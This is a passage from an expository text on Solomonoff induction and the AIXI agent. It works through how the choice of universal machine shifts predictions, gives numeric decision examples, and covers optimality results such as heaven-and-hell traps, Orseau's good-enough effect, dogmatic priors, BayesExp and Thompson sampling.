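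Leike and Hutter explain that the number of mistakes Solomonoff's method makes on a deterministic computable sequence is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the universal machine changes this limit only by a constant. They conclude that prediction works in this sense on any universal machine. The predictions on two machines also approach each other, since both approach the true probabilities. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says the field usually treats the choice of machine as largely insignificant because its theorems are true for every universal machine.

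A predictor that only approximates the mixture has a weaker guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* considers a predictor trained on data from one machine's prior and tested on data from another's. The limit on its error includes a term of order 4^c times the inaccuracy left after training. With c = 10, this factor is about a million. A guarantee of the same form holds after the change of machine, but it is useful only if the training was extremely accurate or the machines are very similar.

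### Whether the prior is subjective

A different machine would reverse the prediction in the tree example. If it had a built-in instruction for three days of fruit and then none, that program could take 5 bits, while fruit every day would still take 10. The odds would then be 32 to 1 in favour of the fruit stopping. After three days of fruit, a robot using this machine would be 97% sure of finding none on the fourth. It would have seen the same fruit as the first robot, and it too would have followed Solomonoff's rule correctly.

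Which description Solomonoff's prior favours depends on the language chosen to write the descriptions in. Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in 1955 with an invented colour, "grue". An emerald is grue if it has already been observed and is green, or has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for the next one. "Green" seems simpler to us, but in a language with "grue" as a basic word, "green" would need the longer definition.

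The invariance theorem is somewhat reassuring in the second robot's case, because the fourth day rules out the program it gave the most weight. But another universal machine could have a built-in instruction for a million days of fruit and then none. For any history so far, some universal machine makes a sudden change tomorrow the most likely outcome. The theorem gives a constant for each pair of machines, but no single constant works for all pairs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) likewise notes that, for a given sequence, one can choose two universal machines to make the ratio between the probabilities they assign to it any number. It reports that many people see this subjectivity as a main challenge for the theory.

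One reply is to agree on a machine in advance. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a minimal machine that everyone could accept as a "Schelling point", the option people settle on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write programs in their preferred languages, but they would have to count the interpreter as part of the program's length. This would prevent anyone from hiding a complicated assumption inside the machine. It would not show that the agreed machine fits the world better than any other, and Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight to the question of which machine is the natural one.

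Another idea is to average over all the machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a predictor that does this and proves that, if it includes every universal machine, the resulting class of priors is equivalent to the class of ordinary Solomonoff priors. Someone still has to choose weights for the machines, and this choice can favour any hypothesis that the choice of a single machine could. *Realism about the external world* instead counts only predictions that hold on every universal machine as predictions of its theory. This removes the subjectivity, but the theory then gives no definite probability for what the tree will do tomorrow.

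It is also doubtful whether the long-run agreement would hold for agents that people could build. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. One can construct such a sequence by always choosing the next bit to be the opposite of the one the predictor considers more likely. Two computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior may fail on different sequences, so their predictions need not converge as they see more data.

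Genewein and colleagues argue that the prior is "not an arbitrary choice", since it follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory, but they accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. Those principles support giving every computable hypothesis some weight and reducing that weight exponentially with length, but they do not determine what counts as short. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that Solomonoff found the one objective prior. However, the subjectivity is in the agent's beliefs. The two robots at the tree disagree about whether fruit will fall tomorrow, but both would count it as a reward of 1 if it did.

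The choice of universal Turing machine can harm AIXI's performance long-term, because AIXI's predictions determine its actions and its actions determine what evidence it receives. Leike and Hutter prove that the invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI's behaviour.

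## One decision worked through with numbers

AIXI's reward sum and the universal mixture ξ come together in the formula for its next action. At step t of a lifetime of m steps, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_a_m Σ_e_m [rₜ + … + r_m] · ξ(e₁…e_m | a₁…a_m)

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) notes that the AIXI model fits on one line but warns readers not to expect to grasp its full meaning from that alone. The equation is easier to follow if read from right to left.

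### Reading the formula from the inside out

A complete possible future consists of an action and a percept for every step from t to m. Its weight, ξ, is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over the programs q that fit both the history and the future percepts. The formula multiplies this weight by the bracket, which is the total reward AIXI would receive in that future.

The sum Σ_e_m then adds these products over every possible last percept, and max_a_m keeps the highest result among the possible last actions. The same two operations repeat for each earlier step, back to the present. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best action rather than its value.

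The bracket represents AIXI's goal, and ξ represents its beliefs. Program length appears only in ξ. Rewards appear in both factors, because ξ predicts them as part of each percept and the bracket adds them up. The alternating sums and maxima are the planning procedure from decision theory, which also works with other goals and beliefs. Replacing ξ with μ gives the formula for AIμ.

The same planning procedure works when the environment is unknown. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) states as a proposition that a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model, so a planner that can use one model can also use a weighted average of many.

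*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compares the alternating sums and maxima to minimax, the method chess programs use to look ahead. A chess program assumes that its opponent will make the most damaging reply, whereas AIXI averages over the environment's replies.

### A constructed example

This example is invented to keep the arithmetic short. AIXI has one cycle left and two possible actions, A and B. Only two environment programs fit its history, q₁ (3 bits long) and q₂ (4 bits long).

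| Action | Reward in q₁ (3 bits) | Reward in q₂ (4 bits) | Observation in both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 00000000 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 01101000 |

As with the fruit tree, the programs are unrealistically short, but only the difference between their lengths matters. The weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so q₁ has probability 2/3 and q₂ has probability 1/3.

With one cycle left, the formula has a single sum and a single maximum. If AIXI takes A, it will see zeros with a reward of 0.4 (probability 2/3) or zeros with no reward (probability 1/3). If it takes B, it will see the irregular string with a reward of 0.3 or 1, with the same probabilities. The values are:

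- A: 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.267
- B: 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.533

AIXI takes B. It would make the same choice with the raw weights, which give A a score of 0.05 and B a score of 0.1. We can add up the programs one at a time because, as Leike proves in a lemma, a policy's value in a mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by their current probabilities.

AIXI takes B, even though it considers q₁ twice as likely as q₂ and A is the better action in q₁. Choosing B over A loses 0.1 reward if q₁ is true and gains 1 if q₂ is true. The possible gain is ten times the possible loss, which more than offsets q₁ being twice as likely.

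The observations play no part in the calculation. B leads to a string that is harder to describe, but this does not count against B. Both q₁ and q₂ must include a description of the irregular string, since each program has to return it if AIXI takes B, so the description lengthens both programs. This can lower a program's weight, but not the value of an action within that program.

### Three other agents in the same situation

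Suppose an agent plans using only the shortest program that fits its history. It assumes that q₁ is true, compares 0.4 with 0.3 and takes A. Its expected reward under ξ is 0.267, half of AIXI's.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes an agent of this kind, called the MDL agent after the principle of minimum description length. It picks the simplest probable environment that the evidence has not ruled out, and acts optimally for that environment until a percept contradicts it. In a deterministic case like this one, the agent picks the remaining environment with the shortest description. When chance plays a part, it weighs an environment's complexity against how well it fits the data.

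Committing to one program can help an agent when the guess is good. Aslanides and colleagues tested simplified agents in a 10 × 10 maze with a reward dispenser at an unknown location. The MDL agent did significantly better than a Bayesian agent that gave every location the same weight. The candidate environments differed only in where the dispenser was, so the researchers could not rank them by program length and ranked them row by row instead. This made the MDL agent favour locations near its starting corner. The Bayesian agent often went deeper into the maze before it had finished checking the nearby tiles.

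The Bayesian agent had a uniform prior, with no preference for simplicity, so the experiment did not compare the MDL agent with AIXI. The Bayesian agent also planned only a few steps ahead, and Aslanides and colleagues report that planning became difficult as the evidence eliminated most of the hypotheses. In terms of the constructed example, the experiment resembles a case where q₁ is true and taking A earns an extra 0.1.

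A second agent, the simplicity seeker, has AIXI's beliefs but maximises the simplicity of its observations instead of reward. It takes A because A always shows zeros, whatever the probabilities of q₁ and q₂. This assumes a universal Turing machine on which the zeros have the shorter description, since with only eight bits the choice of machine could make either string simpler. The agent's goal would fit Wyeth and Hutter's general scheme, for example with a utility of 2^(−K(o)) for an observation o in place of the reward.

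Wanting simple observations is also different from wanting predictable ones. If AIXI takes B, both programs predict the irregular string with certainty, so the string would not surprise anyone who knew the two programs. Only the reward is uncertain. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which Aslanides and colleagues describe as differing from the Bayesian agent only in their utility functions, would be indifferent between A and B because either action reveals which program is true and provides the same 0.918 bits of information.

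AIμ knows the true program. If it is q₁, AIμ takes A and receives 0.4, while AIXI takes B, which has the higher expected reward given what it knows, and receives 0.3. If q₂ is true, both agents take B and receive 1. AIμ's expected reward over the two cases is 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.6, which is 0.067 more than AIXI's. The gap arises because AIXI must choose one action without knowing which program is true. Leike proves that the gap can never be negative, since the best value in a mixture is at most the average of the best values in its components.

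AIXI also does worse than the shortest-program planner and the simplicity seeker if q₁ is true, since they both take A. This is consistent with Genewein and colleagues' claim that no agent achieves a higher expected reward under the universal prior. AIμ does not contradict the claim, because its 0.6 depends on information AIXI lacks.

### Two cycles

Now suppose that AIXI has two cycles left and the same table applies in each. The reward from the first cycle shows which program is true. If it is q₁, the best second action is A, for 0.4. If it is q₂, the best is B, for 1. Before the first cycle, AIXI therefore values the second at 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.6, whichever action it takes first:

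- A first: 0.267 + 0.6 = 0.867
- B first: 0.533 + 0.6 = 1.133

AIXI again starts with B, then switches to A if the reward was 0.3 or repeats B if it was 1. This policy earns 0.7 in total if q₁ is true and 2 if q₂ is true, and the weighted average of those totals is also 1.133.

The formula takes a separate maximum over the second action for each first percept, so AIXI can choose its second action after seeing the first percept, like the robot that could walk back from a bare orchard. The best plan fixed in advance would be B twice, which is worth only 1.067.

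The second cycle also separates two agents that behaved identically in the first:

| Agent | Two-cycle total if q₁ is true | Two-cycle total if q₂ is true | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0.7 | 2 | 1.133 |
| Shortest-program planner | 0.8 | 1 | 0.867 |
| Simplicity seeker | 0.8 | 0 | 0.533 |
| AIμ | 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 |

If q₂ is true, the shortest-program planner takes A and receives no reward. That rules out q₁, so it adopts q₂ and takes B. The simplicity seeker learns the same fact but takes A again, because A still shows zeros. The evidence corrected the planner's mistaken belief. The simplicity seeker had no mistaken belief about the environment to correct, and no evidence about rewards would change what it does.

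The planner recovers because it still gives q₂ a nonzero probability, even though it ignores q₂ while planning. An agent that gave q₂ zero probability could not recover. *AIXIjs* (2017) reports that wrongly ruling out the truth in this way is informally called "Bayes Hell".

### When learning changes the first action

In the example, A and B are equally informative, so the prospect of learning does not affect which one AIXI takes first. It can affect the choice if only one action distinguishes the programs. Suppose A gives a reward of 0.4 in both programs, while B gives 0 in q₁ and 1 in q₂, with the same program lengths and observations as before.

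With one cycle left, A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.333, so AIXI takes A. With two cycles left, starting with A earns 0.4 but gives AIXI no evidence about whether q₁ or q₂ is true. The best second action is then A again, for a total of 0.8. If AIXI starts with B and q₁ is true, it receives nothing and then takes A, for a total of 0.4. If q₂ is true, it takes B twice and receives 2. Starting with B is therefore worth 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 2 = 0.933, which is more than 0.8, so AIXI starts with B.

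AIXI gives up 0.067 of expected reward in the first cycle to find out which program is true. The formula contains no separate bonus for information, which has value here only because it improves the second action. This is why Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI's solution to the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward as implicit.

The shortest-program planner never tries B in this version. It assumes q₁ is true, so it expects 0.4 from A and nothing from B. A produces the same percept in both programs, so taking it can't rule out q₁. If q₂ is true, the planner will keep collecting 0.4 per cycle when it could have had 1. Aslanides and colleagues say that the MDL agent's chosen environment converges to the true one if the true one is among its candidates. That can't hold in this version, because the agent's actions never produce the evidence it would need.

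### Two ways to reverse the choice

Return to the original table with one cycle left, where AIXI takes B. One way to make it take A is to lengthen q₂ and so reduce its weight:

| Length of q₂ | Odds of q₁ to q₂ | Value of A | Value of B | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 2 to 1 | 0.267 | 0.533 | B |
| 5 bits | 4 to 1 | 0.320 | 0.440 | B |
| 6 bits | 8 to 1 | 0.356 | 0.378 | B |
| 7 bits | 16 to 1 | 0.376 | 0.341 | A |

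AIXI switches from B to A when the odds in favour of q₁ pass 10 to 1, because B gains ten times as much in q₂ as it loses in q₁. Each program's rewards are the same in every row. At 7 bits, AIXI takes A because it is fairly sure that it is in q₁, where A gives more reward.

The other way is to restore q₂ to 4 bits and cut B's reward in q₂ from 1 to 0.1. The probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 again, and A is still worth 0.267. B is now worth 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.233, so AIXI takes A. Any reward below 0.2 has the same effect. At exactly 0.2 the actions tie, and AIXI may take either. The cut has to change one reward relative to the others. Leike notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the environment never stops returning percepts.

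Lengthening q₂ changes how probable AIXI considers it, while cutting the reward changes how much an action would yield if q₂ were true. (Strictly, the cut replaces q₂ with a different program of the same length, because a program's output includes the rewards.) AIXI tries to maximise total reward in both cases, and someone who saw only the switch from B to A could not tell which number had changed.

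Neither change affects the shortest-program planner or the simplicity seeker, which take A in every version of the original table so far. Shortening q₂ to 2 bits would make the planner take B, because q₂ would then be the shortest program. To make the simplicity seeker take B, we would have to swap the observations in both programs, so that A showed the irregular string and B showed the zeros. With the original rewards and program lengths, AIXI would still value A at 0.267 and B at 0.533 after the swap.

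## Why accurate prediction does not guarantee high reward

AIXI's predictions come from Solomonoff's theory, which guarantees that a predictor using ξ soon predicts almost as well as one using μ. The guarantee does not extend to reward. An agent's percepts depend on its actions, so it can predict every percept correctly and still receive no reward.

### The guarantee for a predictor

Suppose a predictor guesses the bits of a sequence one at a time, and a program of K bits prints the sequence. The predictor always guesses the bit that has more weight among the programs that still fit. When the guess is wrong, the programs that did not output the correct bit are removed, which eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−K), because the program that prints the sequence is never removed. The predictor therefore makes at most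 K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

Hutter gives a bound that also covers random sequences and losses other than simple mistakes. Let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1. Over any number of steps, a predictor that knows μ has a total expected loss of L_μ, and one that uses ξ has a total of L_ξ. Then

L_ξ − L_μ ≤ 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 √(L_μ · ln 2 · K(μ))

If μ takes 100 bits to describe, the bound gives these limits:

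| Loss of the predictor that knows μ | Most that the ξ predictor can lose in addition | Extra loss as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | – |
| 1,000 | 665 | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 5,404 | 5.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 52,794 | 0.5% |

The extra loss keeps growing when μ is random, but much more slowly than the unavoidable loss. Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution if computing time is ignored.

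The argument about halving weights works because the predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed. A forecaster who wrongly expects sunshine still sees the rain, and her mistake does not change tomorrow's weather. An agent sees only the results of the action it took, not what other actions would have led to, and its mistakes can change what happens later.

### Heaven and hell

Hutter reports that no acting agent can have a comparable bound, and two very simple environments prove it. In both, the agent's first action determines every later reward. In μ₀, action 0 leads to heaven, where every step pays 1, and action 1 leads to hell, where every step pays 0. In μ₁, action 1 leads to heaven and action 0 to hell. Over a lifetime of m steps, the totals are:

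| First action | Total reward in μ₀ | Total reward in μ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | m | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | m |

A deterministic policy must choose its first action before it receives any percept, so it takes the same first action in both environments and gets nothing in one of them, whereas AIμ gets m in either. Randomising the action only divides the loss between the two environments. An agent that takes action 0 with probability p has an expected reward of pm in μ₀ and (1 − p)m in μ₁, so it expects at most m/2 in at least one of them.

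Both environments have short programs. If 50 bits are enough for each, a bound like the one for prediction would limit the shortfall to about 69 units of reward, but the actual shortfall over a million steps is a million units.

The agent in hell is still an excellent predictor. If μ₀ and μ₁ are the only candidates, it learns from the first reward which one it is in, and then correctly expects a reward of 0 at every step. It also knows which action it should have taken, but can no longer use this knowledge. AIXI's first action would depend on which of the two programs was shorter, so a one-bit difference in length could determine whether its total reward is m or 0.

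In Hutter's other example, which has no trap, an agent faces something like a combination lock with 2^20 (about a million) settings. One setting earns a reward of 1 each time the agent enters it, and the rest earn nothing. Describing the right setting takes about 20 bits, but the agent can only try settings one by one, and in the worst case it fails more than a million times before finding the right one. If the lock showed the correct setting after every attempt, as a prediction task does, the agent would know it after one failure.

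The agent here can fail as many as 2^K(μ) times, compared with a bound of K(μ) for predicting a fixed sequence. Hutter calls a limit of 2^K(μ) useless in practice, because no agent lives that long in a complicated environment. The limit becomes useful only if early percepts contain most of the information about μ. For example, a note with the combination written on it would reduce the remaining complexity to almost nothing. Hutter does not count either example against AIXI, because no agent that starts without knowing μ could do better.

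### AIXI learns the value of what it does

AIXI does have a guarantee about its estimates of reward. If an agent follows a policy π in an environment μ that is part of the mixture, the value it expects from π approaches the value π really has:

V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0

Both values measure future reward given the history so far, and the convergence happens with probability one. Researchers call this on-policy convergence because it applies to the policy the agent is following. AIXI therefore learns how much reward its own behaviour will bring. Leike points out that another policy may bring far more, and that if AIXI underestimates that policy, it may never follow it and so never discover the error.

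The earlier example of actions A and B shows how large the loss can be. In the version where AIXI gave up some reward to learn, A paid 0.4 in both programs, while B paid 0 in q₁ and 1 in q₂. Suppose now that AIXI lives for ever with a discount factor of 0.9, and scale the values so that receiving 0.4 at every step is worth 0.4. If q₁ is true, trying B wastes one step and is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If q₂ is true, B is worth 1. With q₂ four bits longer than q₁, the odds against it are 16 to 1, so trying B is worth

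16/17 × 0.36 + 1/17 × 1 = 0.398

This is slightly less than 0.4, so AIXI takes A. Both programs predict the same result for A, so the odds stay at 16 to 1 and AIXI takes A at every later step. If q₂ is true, AIXI misses out on 0.6 reward each time, even though its predictions about A are always correct and its estimate of its own future reward is exactly right.

A more patient agent explores more. With a discount factor of 0.99, AIXI tries B unless q₂ is at least eight bits longer than q₁. But for any fixed discount factor, AIXI will not try B if q₂ is sufficiently longer than q₁.

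By 2003, Hutter had noticed that accurate prediction does not guarantee high reward. He had proved that AIXI's predictions converge for the actions it takes. He explained that its choices would approach those of AIμ if its predictions for the actions it does not take converged at a similar rate, but admitted that they do not in some important environments.

### How an agent decides that its reward is good enough

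Despite these difficulties, Hutter's main claim in 2003 was "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". He reasoned by analogy with prediction, where no method learns much faster than Solomonoff's. Since heaven and hell rule out a guarantee about total reward, he suggested counting wrong decisions instead. By that count, an agent that ends up in hell has made one mistake, and Hutter thought it unfair to blame it more heavily for a choice it had no information about. He claimed that the proportion of wrong decisions AIXI makes would tend to zero in every relevant environment, though he allowed that there might be strange exceptions.

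Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can fail even in the long run. The proof Leike gives uses on-policy convergence to show this. It applies to the orchard robot as follows.

In the home orchard, the agent receives a reward of ½ at every step. A path leads away from the orchard and eventually returns, and the agent receives no reward while walking it. The walk takes longer each time, so that it fills nearly all of the agent's effective horizon, the stretch of future that contains almost all of the discounted value. Call this environment μ, and suppose that AIXI sets off down the path infinitely often. The true value of its policy at those moments approaches zero, so by on-policy convergence its own estimate of that value must also approach zero.

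But the estimate can't approach zero. Let w be the initial weight of μ. Since μ is deterministic and is the true environment, evidence can never reduce its weight. Staying at home in μ is worth ½, so AIXI's estimated value for its best policy is always at least w/2. AIXI therefore stops using the path after some step t₀.

A second environment is identical until t₀, but from then on the path leads straight to an orchard that gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has the same history in both environments and no longer tries the path, so it receives ½ per step forever when it could have received 1.

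Leike reports that Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". AIXI stops exploring because it calculates, correctly given its beliefs, that another walk would lower its expected reward. Every decision after t₀ is wrong, so Hutter's claim still fails if we count decisions instead of rewards. A road that is useless for years and then leads somewhere is not very strange, though one could still argue that the second environment is one of Hutter's strange exceptions because its path improves just after AIXI stops exploring it. Orseau's result also applies to any fixed prior, so choosing a better universal machine would not avoid it.

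In 2011, Tor Lattimore and Hutter studied whether a different agent could do better. They called a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best achievable value tends to zero with probability one. They proved that no deterministic policy has this property.

Leike's discussion suggests why. An agent that stops exploring, as AIXI does, will miss any later change in its environment. An agent that never stops must keep exploring for a whole effective horizon at a time. If there is nothing new to find, each exploration reduces the value it achieves, so the gap between that value and the optimal value keeps reappearing. Leike emphasises that the impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies, so it does not apply to agents that sometimes choose at random.

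A more modest aim, which Lattimore and Hutter called weak asymptotic optimality, requires only that the average of the gap over time tends to zero. An agent can achieve this and still explore for ever, as long as it explores more and more rarely. AIXI does not achieve even this, because its gap is ½ at every step after t₀.

### Priors that stop AIXI from learning at all

In Orseau's example, AIXI behaves sensibly until it stops exploring. Leike and Hutter show that a poor choice of universal machine can make it behave badly from the first step. They construct two such machines, and both resulting priors are legitimate universal priors because they give every candidate environment some weight.

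The indifference prior is for an agent with a lifetime of m steps and two possible actions, 0 and 1. It uses a new machine built from an ordinary universal machine U. The new machine reads m extra bits at the start of every program, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 0, the machine passes the agent's action to the rest of the program. If the bit is 1, it passes the opposite action.

With a lifetime of one step, every program p for U now has two versions of the same length, 0p and 1p, which swap the rewards for actions 0 and 1. AIXI gives both versions equal weight, so it expects the same reward from either action. With more steps, experience does not help, because each new step has its own extra bit, which the history does not reveal. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

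The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy that a program can compute. Leike and Hutter choose such a policy π and a small number ε, then define an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν returns percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to hell, where it receives 0 for ever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

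With ε = 0.001, ν starts with 99.9% of the weight and ξ with 0.1%. While AIXI follows π, the two give every percept the same probability, so no observation can change these shares. At every step, AIXI compares two options:

- Leaving π brings nothing if ν is true, and at most 1 if ξ is. It is worth no more than about 0.1% of 1, which is just under 0.001.
- Staying with π is worth whatever ξ expects from π, because ν and ξ agree about it.

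AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.001 from doing so, because it has too much to lose by trying something else. If π is to remain under a tree that gives a reward of 0.002 per step, the orchard robot will stay there, even if the next tree gives 1. Leike and Hutter prove that, when the agent has a finite lifetime, for any policy there is a universal mixture under which that policy is the only optimal one.

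They apply this to the task Solomonoff's theory handles best, in which an agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. It earns ⅓ per step on average, which is less than the ½ an agent would earn by guessing at random but well above ε, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior follows it.

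AIXI does this badly even though it may know the sequence. Suppose every bit is 1 and π guesses 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Each reward shows whether the guess was right, so AIXI soon predicts correctly that its next guess of 0 will earn nothing. It still guesses 0 because it believes that guessing 1 at that step would almost certainly end all future reward. AIXI plans correctly to maximise total reward, but it relies on a mistaken belief that it never tests.

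### The defence that these machines are unnatural

Nobody would choose such a machine except to prove a point, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural. The difficulty is to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to compare it with an ordinary reference machine U and require that each can run the other's programs with only a short emulator, also called a compiler. Leike lists upper limits for the length of the compilers, including a third construction, the Gödel prior:

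| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) + a constant | 0 |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself. PA stands for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

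The proposal deals well with the indifference prior. An agent that lives for a million steps needs a compiler of a million bits, and no program on the bad machine is shorter than that. The machine also has to match the agent's lifetime, so if the agent lives longer than planned, its later actions make a difference again. Prediction has a similar weakness, since a limit of K mistakes allows a mistake at every one of the first m steps if K is larger than m.

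The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. With ε = 0.001, the compiler in the right-hand column is only 10 bits long, and the one in the other column is also short if π is simple, such as a policy of always taking the same action. A 10-bit compiler would add at most 10 mistakes for a predictor of a fixed sequence, by the invariance theorem, but it can make AIXI lose nearly all of its reward forever.

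The Gödel prior affects only AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, which follows a policy only after proving that the policy does not exaggerate its own value. While running any program, Leike's machine also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and it would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, it never finds one and gives the same results as U. But by Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl, which uses those axioms, cannot rule out the false value and has no verified policy to follow. Program lengths are the same on both machines, so comparing them does not reveal the problem.

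Leike and Hutter object that the proposal only moves the choice to the reference machine U. If U is dogmatic, machines close to U will be too. They also discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to do without a reference machine. Müller considered how likely universal machines are to simulate one another, given the lengths of their compilers. He looked for a stable distribution over the machines to serve as a neutral average, but found that none exists.

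The defence still has some merit. On an ordinary machine, a program that punishes any departure from π has to encode both π and the punishment. If this takes 40 extra bits, the program has about 2^(−40) of the weight of the same program without the threat. AIXI would ignore this one threat unless it expected almost no gain from leaving π. Leike and Hutter's theorems show that some universal machines produce absurd behaviour, not that a typical one does. But the existence of such machines is enough to undermine Hutter's claim of universal optimality, because his definition of AIXI allows any universal machine. The defence also does not answer Orseau's result, which holds on natural machines as well.

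### Guarantees that do hold, and what they cost

The simplest way to remove the threat of hell is to shorten the agent's horizon to one step. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI then succeeds at sequence prediction. In the example with every third bit, an agent that counts only the next reward ignores the threat of later punishment, so it departs from π when it expects π's next guess to be wrong and finds out that no punishment follows. But such an agent is useless for anything that requires planning, including the chess openings and the distant orchard.

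Restricting the environment also helps. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the latest percept and action. If the process is also ergodic, the agent keeps returning to every situation whatever it does, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of ergodic processes with finitely many states, provided its effective horizon keeps growing. This is because exploring such an environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, which become a smaller share of the horizon as it grows. For example, 1,000 steps are half of a horizon of 2,000 steps but only a thousandth of a horizon of a million.

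Both conditions are necessary. Leike explains that with a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in an ergodic process. The theorem also requires a prior that covers only ergodic processes. AIXI's prior includes environments with hells, so AIXI may avoid exploring to stay out of them, even when the true environment has none.

A third approach is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. At each decision, Lattimore's agent BayesExp calculates the most information it could expect to gain about its environment within its effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it spends the whole horizon gathering information. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so BayesExp never permanently stops exploring while there is something to learn. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in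 every computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses, if its effective horizon grows slowly enough compared with its age.

The extra exploration can be disastrous. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A robot may have to jump off a cliff even if it is almost sure the fall will be fatal, because some computable environment has treasure at the bottom. The robot can still be asymptotically optimal, because once an agent is in an inescapable trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore optimal. Leike credits Toby Ord with the formulation that, where mistakes can be permanent, an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

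A Thompson sampling agent explores by drawing one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acting optimally for that environment over an effective horizon, and then drawing again. Leike proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value tends to zero in every environment in its class. The result holds regardless of how the horizon grows, but the agent can again lose a lot of reward early on.

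In one of his examples, an agent chooses repeatedly among 101 levers. The first always gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.999. One of the other 100, each equally likely, always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 steps, a Bayesian agent that always pulls the first lever gets 0.1 less reward than it would from the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, so it gets about 50 less. If both continued, Thompson sampling would overtake the Bayesian agent, but only after about 50,000 steps, because it gains just 0.001 per step.

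This kind of loss is called regret, the difference between the total reward of the best policy for the true environment and the total the agent receives. In heaven and hell, regret grows by 1 at every step for any agent that chose wrongly, so the average regret per step stays at 1. Leike uses this example to show that no agent can make its average regret tend to zero in every computable environment, because it may get caught in a trap. He also proves a more limited guarantee: if an environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes, and the discounting meets certain conditions, then average regret tends to zero for any agent whose expected gap tends to zero. This guarantee applies to Thompson sampling but not to AIXI in general, because AIXI's gap can stay at ½ for ever.

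## In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the highest possible value under ξ, which is how Hutter defined it. A policy's value under ξ, V(π, ξ), is the total reward it can expect on average over all environments, weighted by the simplicity prior. Its value under μ, V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect in the true environment. AIμ has the highest possible value under μ. AIXI can receive only half of the available reward in the true environment for ever and still be optimal under ξ.

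### One choice, two values

The two values can favour different actions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note if she says yes, and the questioner keeps it if she says no. By the thirteenth round, an intelligent player has worked this out and says yes every time, but she doesn't know that the questioner will shoot her if she says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter call yes the most intelligent answer given what the player knows, though not the most successful one. Yes has the higher value under her beliefs even though no has the higher value under μ.

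AIXI was in a milder version of this position when it chose action B, although A yields 0.1 more reward if q₁ is the true program.

Hutter accepts that other policies can beat AIXI in the true environment, μ. Any policy that relies on a closer estimate of μ than AIXI's ξ will do so, although it will probably do worse in other environments. For example, a robot that comes with a map of its orchard collects more fruit there than AIXI, which has to find the trees first, but the robot may collect less than AIXI in an orchard that doesn't match the map.

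The robot's owner cares about V(π, μ), but calculating it requires knowing μ. V(π, ξ) doesn't require that knowledge, and Hutter treats it as an estimate of V(π, μ). How good the estimate is depends on the prior.

### From an ordering to a score

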